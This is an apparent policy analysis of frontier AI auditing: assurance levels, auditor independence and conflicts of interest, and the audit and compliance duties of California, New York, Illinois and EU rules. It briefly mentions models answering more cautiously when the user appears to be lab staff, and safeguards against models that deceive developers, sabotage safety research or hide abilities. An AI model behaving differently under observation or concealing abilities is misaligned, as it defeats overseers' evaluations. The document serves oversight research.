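Much of the argument for independent auditors concerns developers' internal use of their models. A model can cause harm before its release, or without ever being released, and internal tools often have broader permissions than the product. Auditors would therefore examine the company's decision-making and computing hardware as well as its models. If the hardware has done far more computation than the known training runs account for, the company may have a model it hasn't disclosed, or may not know what its own staff are doing. Records of who wrote a document, and under what incentives, help auditors decide how far to trust it.

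The distinction between auditing a developer and auditing its models is older than this plan. In *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023), Mökander, Schuett and colleagues proposed three layers: governance audits of the companies that build models, audits of the models before release, and audits of the applications that others build on them. In a survey that Schuett and colleagues published the same year, 98% of the 51 experts who responded agreed that leading labs should commission third-party model audits. On average, they also supported third-party governance audits, although developers at the time were inviting outsiders to do little except test.

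### Four levels of assurance

The researchers propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust. The costs are rough estimates, and the readiness dates are forecasts the researchers made in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface; organisation chart; written statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
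| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs; safety cases; decision records; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

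At AAL-1, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. They test the model with its classifiers on and off, read its chains of thought, and ask key staff who reports to whom. They may find an obvious dangerous ability, or a glaring mismatch between a policy and the documents they receive, but they can't find out whether staff do what the documents describe. The researchers accept that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first examples of AAL-1.

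AAL-2 is the first level that includes anything like a compliance review. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, read release checklists and records of concerns that staff raised with management, and ask people in several departments how decisions really get made. They also use statistical patterns in the model's output to check that customers get the same model they tested. These checks should expose careless work and cherry-picked results. But the auditors assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them, so they can miss problems in any part of the company they didn't sample.

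The interviews may be the most valuable part of this level. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 used methods close to those of AAL-2, but it covered only one risk and didn't check whether Anthropic had kept its promises.

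At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years, follows major decisions as the company makes them, and may examine anything. The auditor should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audit, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit.

AAL-4 is meant for a company that is trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would arrive unannounced, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. The researchers compare this to verifying an arms control treaty and think it might one day be needed for an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The dates in the table depend on large investments being made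 soon after that.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. This seems realistic about cost, but the minimum would do almost nothing to establish whether developers follow their safety frameworks. A developer could truthfully advertise an independent audit even if nobody had compared its conduct with its framework. Most customers wouldn't notice, because they won't know what AAL-1 means.

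*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the plan's upper levels as the broadest audit scope in the literature, but notes that nobody had proposed auditing what a company's staff understand. This gap could matter a great deal if AI does much of the research, because staff may approve work they can no longer follow.

### Findings that expire

A finding about an AI company can be out of date within days, so the proposal calls for more frequent checks on things that change faster. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would monitor whatever changes fastest, such as how the model responds to users and which filters are on.

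Each finding would also list the conditions it depends on, such as a specific model version with specific safeguards. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would be invalid until an auditor had reviewed it again. For compliance findings, a new version of the framework should surely count as a material change.

Continuous monitoring might have exposed the missing classifiers within days if it had covered the contractor platforms. Deciding which changes are material enough to suspend the certificate is harder. Companies would soon ignore the certificate if every small update suspended it, but the flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers was a small change.

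Auditors also can't assume that a model behaves the same way for everyone. Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models identical tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An auditor who uses a staff account might therefore see slightly more cautious behavior than a customer would.

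### What AVERI has done so far

Brundage also co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that wants to make such audits universal. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that AVERI launched publicly on 15 January 2026. By then it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking to cover 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's identically titled summary of the Fortune story.

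The Decoder reported that some of AVERI's funding came from current and former employees of AI companies, who in Brundage's words "know where the bodies are buried". Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, would benefit if insurers demanded audits. Brundage states in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides most of the funding, and that five AI developers and cloud companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered free use of their models. These ties would be more worrying if AVERI planned to become a large audit firm, but it sees itself mainly as a think tank and plans only a few pilot audits to show that the idea works. No public account of a completed pilot has turned up, though one could be under way in private.

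AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and SecureBio. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the systems. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard without being able to review whether a developer follows its safety framework. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold standard.

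An AVERI researcher has also built BenchRisk, a tool for judging the quality of AI benchmarks. An auditor could use it to vouch for a company's private tests without publishing the questions.

### Auditors whom the companies pay

The main objection to these proposals is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a lenient report may do more harm than no report because it makes readers less cautious.

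Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the underlying accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The complaint is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from rules that favour established firms.

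The best-known warning comes from financial auditing, where Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. Both companies collapsed after the fraud came out. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so *Frontier AI Auditing* isn't quite right to present the case as an example of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. But Enron was a very important client for the Houston office that did the work, and about half of the money was for services other than auditing.

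*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

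This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. The researchers made the changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than most claims about AI, since a second person can measure the same chimney. But many compliance questions can be checked in a similar way. For example, a second auditor can look up whether a classifier was on.

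#### Who chooses the auditor

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several proposals for keeping auditors independent, including audit committees and having a regulator assign auditors in rotation from a roster. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding.

Randomly assigning auditors, which worked in Gujarat, would be harder in AI because there are few auditors to rotate. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes. If only three or four firms could do the work, each company would soon be assigned the same auditor again.

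Anthropic's RSP has a milder rule, under which the company chooses the reviewers of its Risk Reports and the LTBT approves them. This is better than leaving the choice to the managers whose work is under review, because the LTBT could refuse a reviewer known to be lenient. But the LTBT can only accept or reject the reviewers the company proposes, and it can't easily know about tougher ones the company didn't propose. The RSP also doesn't mention LTBT approval for the yearly compliance review, where a lenient reviewer would be just as useful to the company. It would be easy to extend the rule to that review, and better still to let the LTBT choose the reviewers itself.

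#### Rules on fees and other services

AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on the result. This is necessary, but auditors would still have an incentive to please clients who might hire them again. Other industries also treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. A firm specializing in AI would struggle to stay under such a limit. If its only clients were the six companies in the White House accord, paying equal amounts, each would provide about 17% of its revenue. A large accounting firm would easily stay under the limit, as Andersen would have with Enron. A firm-wide cap would therefore exclude the people who know most about AI without preventing the best-known audit failure. Applying the cap to each office or partner would make more sense.

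The RSP is much more permissive than *Frontier AI Auditing* about income, since it rules out only teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A team that earned 90% of its income from them could still qualify, unless Anthropic counted the fees as a financial interest. The RSP is stricter about ownership, barring reviewers and their organisations from having any financial interest in Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let experts who aren't leading the audit hold shares if they disclose them, out of concern that the pool of experts would otherwise be too small.

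The researchers would also like someone other than the developer to pay for audits, such as insurers, customers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry. Insurers have good reason to want accurate reports, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But they have less reason to care about a catastrophe their policies exclude, or about a developer's broken promise that is unlikely to lead to a claim. The researchers don't recommend a particular funding arrangement, because there is little evidence on which works best.

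A ban on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit is easier to defend. It would have removed about half of what Andersen stood to lose by upsetting Enron. It also stops auditors from reviewing their own work, which Desai gives as an example of doubtful objectivity. For instance, a firm that helped a developer design its biosecurity tests couldn't credibly audit them. The ban leaves fewer firms eligible, but companies can plan for this by keeping their advisers and auditors separate from the start.

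None of these rules covers unpaid auditors. METR takes no money for its assessments but needs access, which a developer can withdraw. Auditors who work inside a company may also come to like the people they are checking. Chiodo mentions the desk, the badge and the Friday drinks at the company, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors alongside staff is likely to lead to "cultural capture". Rotating auditors in and out of a team would help, though each new auditor needs time to learn how the company works.

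#### Who checks the auditors

After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect financial auditors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a similar body for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors and have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access as the first. It could also withdraw accreditation, which would discourage leniency even if companies kept paying their auditors, because an auditor that was lenient with one client would risk its whole business.

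Oversight of financial auditing reveals weaknesses, though conflicts of interest remain a problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a British regulator's finding that the six largest UK audit firms didn't formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. AI auditors will probably rely on such tools even more.

An overseer also needs standards for judging auditors' work. NetChoice (2026), a trade group that opposed a mandatory audit law in Illinois, objected that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. This was largely true of risk assessments, but the objection is weaker for compliance reviews, because a second auditor can check the same logs and board papers for anything the first one missed.

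Such a body will take years to build, but the six companies are due to hire their auditors within weeks. In the meantime, each company could let its independent directors choose the auditor. It could also publish the auditor's name, fee, other work for the company, and what the auditor is allowed to examine. A company that did all this could still get a lenient audit, but outsiders would have some basis for suspecting that the audit was lenient.

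## What laws and codes require

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires AI developers to let outsiders test their models or check whether they follow their safety frameworks. But California can already fine a company for breaking its framework, and Illinois will require a yearly outside audit starting in 2028. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice must have outsiders test their models, but they assess for themselves whether they follow their frameworks.

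| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Must outsiders test the model? | Must outsiders check adherence? | Who can penalise a breach of the developer's own framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, but the developer must disclose evaluators' role | No | State Attorney General: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No, same disclosure | No | State Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
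| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 | No, same disclosure | **Yes, every year** | State Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No | Yes, every year from 2026 | Nobody, because of the veto |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but backed by the AI Act | **Yes, with two exceptions** | No, the developer assesses itself | Nobody for that alone; the European Commission can fine breaches of the AI Act |
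| US access before release | Voluntary | The government may test models | No | Nobody |

The three state acts share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties apply to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

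### California's two attempts at audits

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety protocol, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have had to check that developers met all of these duties, including whether they had followed their own protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that singling out models by size and cost could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

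SB 53 followed in 2025, and for part of that year it also included audits. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a draft that would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of the audits among several changes intended to address opponents' concerns. Another California Legislature analysis shows that the maximum penalty also fell, from $10 million to $1 million.

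The final text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When it releases a new model, the developer must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can meet both requirements by truthfully reporting that.

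Under SB 53, a developer that promises outside testing in its safety framework has to keep the promise, because failing to follow the framework violates the law. The same would apply to a promised compliance review. SB 53 can therefore turn a voluntary commitment into a legal duty, provided the developer puts it in the framework and words it firmly enough that not following it would be a breach.

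SB 53 also defines deployment, which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) does not, so the law can settle part of a dispute that the RSP's wording leaves open. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The summary for a new model is due by the time the company deploys it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few outside partners some weeks before it published the system card, so whether the card was late under SB 53 depends on why they had the model. The summary was not yet due if the partners were mainly testing the model, but it probably was if they were mainly using it for their own work. Nobody is known to have alleged that Anthropic missed this deadline.

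#### How the state would learn of a breach

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections of the developer's records. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of the developer's assessments of risk from internal use, but neither is designed to reveal that staff skipped a promised test.

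Employees are a more likely source. SB 53 protects those who work on the risk of serious incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, including by breaking its own framework. The legislature removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill. That looks unfortunate after the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers, since contractors were the ones using the affected platforms.

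### New York asks for more detail

Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they align the act with SB 53 and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules. Under the act's text, however, the Attorney General, not the department, sues when a developer breaks its own framework. The department's new AI office will handle incident reports and can levy penalties for missing or false registration details.

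The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's approach. This difference could be important because a developer can face a penalty in New York for failing to publish a compliant document, and a framework full of phrases like "as appropriate" might not comply. A court or the department would still have to decide how much detail is enough.

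### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Trade groups opposed the audits, but OpenAI endorsed the bill and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws" (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

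The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit of compliance with Section 10, which requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it. An auditor must therefore compare the developer's conduct with its framework. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor must also examine some of the developer's claims about risk. For example, an auditor might want to examine Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled its rate of progress, when its private estimate was a factor just below two.

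The audit report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest

The word "substantially" lets the auditor overlook small lapses, so a late evaluation like Anthropic's in 2024 might not appear in the report. That is reasonable if the aim is to find serious breaches, but a favourable report wouldn't show that the company kept every promise. The act also doesn't specify what the auditor should do when a promise is too vague to assess.

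#### Independence and access

The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or hiring people with expertise in the safety of advanced models. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. The act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, require companies to rotate auditors, or expressly ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

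The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. This access should be enough to check approvals and dates. It is less clear whether it covers live systems, since someone could argue that a classifier's configuration isn't a "material". An auditor who accepted that argument could miss a gap like Anthropic's.

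Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials to obtain some. It would have been better to give the Attorney General, the only official who can penalise the developer, a clear right to the full report. Without one, a developer could redact the details of a breach from the Attorney General's copy.

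#### When the first audits will arrive

The duty to hire an auditor starts in January 2028, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The first public report may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

A federal law could change what the audit covers before then. Illinois may designate a federal law as equivalent to its own, and developers can then choose to follow the federal law instead. The federal law would have to require outside audits, but the clause mentions audits of risk assessments and incident reporting, not of adherence to the developer's framework. A developer might therefore have its risk assessments reviewed instead of its compliance with its framework. However, Illinois would have good grounds to refuse to designate such a law, because the federal requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own.

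### Other audit laws and bills

California has started to regulate auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported in September on new laws for independent verification organisations and a state registry. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for these organisations, and that AB 1405 prohibits anyone not on the registry from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

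None of these measures requires a developer to hire an auditor. They could still affect voluntary reviews, because an organisation like METR may have to register if its work counts as an AI audit. This should do little harm if registration is easy, but if it is difficult, California could reduce the supply of reviewers before any developer has to use one.

A newer California proposal, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). If it passes, California will have revived the third-party auditing it dropped from SB 53, in a more intrusive form than a yearly audit.

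### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. It doesn't require outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

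The safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. A company may skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If no outside evaluator took part, the company must justify this in its report on the model.

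Evaluators must get adequate access, information and time. The developer may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without their permission, which makes it harder to train the model on their questions. These rules are far more demanding than anything in the American state acts.

The Code's provisions on adherence are much weaker in that they don't require an outside compliance review. Signatories must carry out the measures in their frameworks, and they must assess the frameworks at least every twelve months once a covered model is on the market. The company does this assessment itself, covering both the framework's adequacy and its own adherence. For adherence, it must record each instance in which it didn't follow the framework and why, and plan how to prevent further lapses. The Code also calls for internal assurance of the company's risk management, and external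 assurance where appropriate.

A written list of lapses would give an outside reviewer a useful starting point. Anthropic's list of its 2024 lapses shows that such a self-assessment can be informative. The Code would allow a developer to hire someone to check the list.

#### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies, and its full enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, which would include records of the yearly self-assessment. If the documents aren't enough to show whether a company complies, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

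Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the $1 million maximum that California can seek for a single violation. The EU fines are for breaking the act or obstructing the Commission. A signatory that broke its own framework would give the Commission good evidence that it wasn't managing risk as the act requires, but the Commission would still have to show that it had broken the act. A company could break a promise that went beyond the act's requirements without breaking the act.

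### Government access before release

An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for the federal government to review new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, says the government can get access up to 30 days before release. This process is best treated as external model evaluation, because officials with access to a model can find out what it can do, but they can't learn from it whether the developer's board received its quarterly updates or whether a safeguard covers every platform.

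The process may be less voluntary than it looks. Lawfare calls it a licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. That action gives companies a strong reason to cooperate with testing, but it doesn't require them to follow their safety frameworks.

### Which of Anthropic's documents binds

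Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53. It treats its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary policy that may go beyond or differ from what the law requires. On the most natural reading, California can penalise a breach of the Frontier Compliance Framework but not of the RSP.

SB 53 penalises a developer for not complying with "its own frontier AI framework". The singular most plausibly refers to the framework the developer published to meet the legal requirement, not to a separate voluntary policy such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A court that counted every voluntary policy as binding would also discourage companies from writing any. Someone could still argue that the RSP is covered, because it fits the act's definition of a framework quite well: "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and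 mitigate catastrophic risks".

The RSP can still matter legally because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements that aren't about the binding framework. Anthropic probably would not violate SB 53 if it broke the RSP and admitted it, but it might if it broke the RSP while publicly claiming to follow it, unless that claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

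The classifier gap shows how far the two documents can diverge. SB 53 was in force for more than three months of the gap, and for the first part of that time the gap was probably a breach of the RSP. Whether it was also unlawful depends on the commitments in the Frontier Compliance Framework about contractors and reduced safeguards, which a review of the RSP alone wouldn't cover. A reviewer hired to check "compliance" would need to state which document they checked, and ideally would check both.

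Anthropic's SB 53 framework and its RSP may also change at different times. SB 53 lets a developer publish a material change to its framework up to 30 days after making it, whereas Anthropic's procedure is to publish changes to its RSP before they take effect. Outsiders may therefore judge a company by an SB 53 framework that has been out of date for up to 30 days.

### Whether penalties reward weak frameworks

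In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab argues that penalising non-compliance creates a perverse incentive, because developers who commit to little will find it easiest to comply. Suppose one developer promises outside tests before every release and misses one, while a competitor promises to consider outside tests "where appropriate" and commissions none. Only the first has clearly broken its framework, although it did more testing.

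SB 53's penalty gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, and their lawyers have presumably noticed, but it is harder to tell how much the penalty changes what companies write. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues catalogued in 2025 predates SB 53's entry into force, so the penalty can't be its main cause. Anthropic weakened some promises in the RSP in February 2026, but it gave other reasons, and the RSP probably isn't the document that exposes it to fines.

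The fines are also small. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. That gives a company little financial reason to comply with its framework or to rewrite it to avoid fines. A larger fine would strengthen both incentives. The acts also don't explain how to count violations. A gap that lasted eleven months could be one violation or many, and a lawyer advising on the wording of a framework would have to consider the possibility of many.

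Publicity probably matters more than the fine. A company that breaks a clear promise gets bad headlines, and one that publishes an empty framework may get a poor grade from outside experts and awkward questions from customers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, it is worth holding companies to their existing safety commitments even if the law doesn't dictate what those should be. This is a fair defence of SB 53 as a first step, but a less persuasive reason to stop there, because most customers will never read a framework.

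A developer can also limit the damage by keeping a second, voluntary document. Anthropic can put ambitious plans in the RSP without risking a fine each time it falls short, but then nobody can enforce those plans.

#### Setting a minimum standard

A more direct remedy is to require frameworks to meet a minimum standard of content. New York partly does this by requiring detail. The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to include particular measures and assess whether their framework is adequate, so a signatory couldn't escape its duties by writing a framework that promised almost nothing.

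Schwab would add a mandatory independent assessment in which assessors check compliance, repeat the developer's capability tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether its framework is adequate. Only the judgment of adequacy addresses the incentive to write a weak framework. Schwab admits that it is also the hardest part to put into practice, because there is no authoritative standard for adequacy. Schwab proposes passing the requirement first and having the regulator work out criteria afterwards. Assessors would be accredited and could not be bound by confidentiality agreements that keep findings from the regulator.

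Doing it in that order risks making assessors pass or fail companies on criteria that nobody has tested. An intermediate step would be to require each promise to be specific enough for an auditor to judge whether the company kept it. Companies would then gain much less from being vague, though their frameworks could still be inadequate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports, so the report comes from people close to both the developers and the state.

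### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known allegation under these laws came in February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had done so at a launch, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. OpenAI's framework calls in some cases for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project argued that the "High" rating triggered those safeguards and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

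OpenAI replied that this was a misreading. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it didn't consider that condition met. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and noted that it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model.

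The timing of that clarification helps OpenAI somewhat, because the company wrote down its reading before the complaint and so didn't invent it as a defence. But it did so just when the stricter reading would have applied, and in a document about one model instead of in the framework itself. If the clarification only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI may well have complied. If it changed the meaning, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days, and releasing the model under a rule that the framework didn't yet contain would be hard to defend.

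To settle this, a reviewer would want to see how staff interpreted the clause before anyone knew that GPT-5.3-Codex would be rated "High", and what evidence they had about the model's autonomy. An outside evaluator could help assess the model's autonomy, but could not establish what the framework required.

SB 53 makes an exception for misleading statements made in good faith, so a reasonable misunderstanding could excuse a claim by OpenAI that it had complied with its framework. The act has no such exception for failing to comply. A court could therefore find a violation even if everyone at OpenAI had honestly believed that the safeguards weren't required, although honesty might reduce the penalty.

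By early December 2026, no public enforcement action over the allegation had turned up, nor had any public case in which a regulator found that a developer broke its framework under SB 53 or the EU rules. California's Attorney General may have investigated privately, or may have decided that the clause, which both sides can read their own way, was too ambiguous for a good first case. The public in California has only the accusation and the denial to go on. The Illinois act would at least have required an auditor to examine the question in the yearly audit and report any material deviation.
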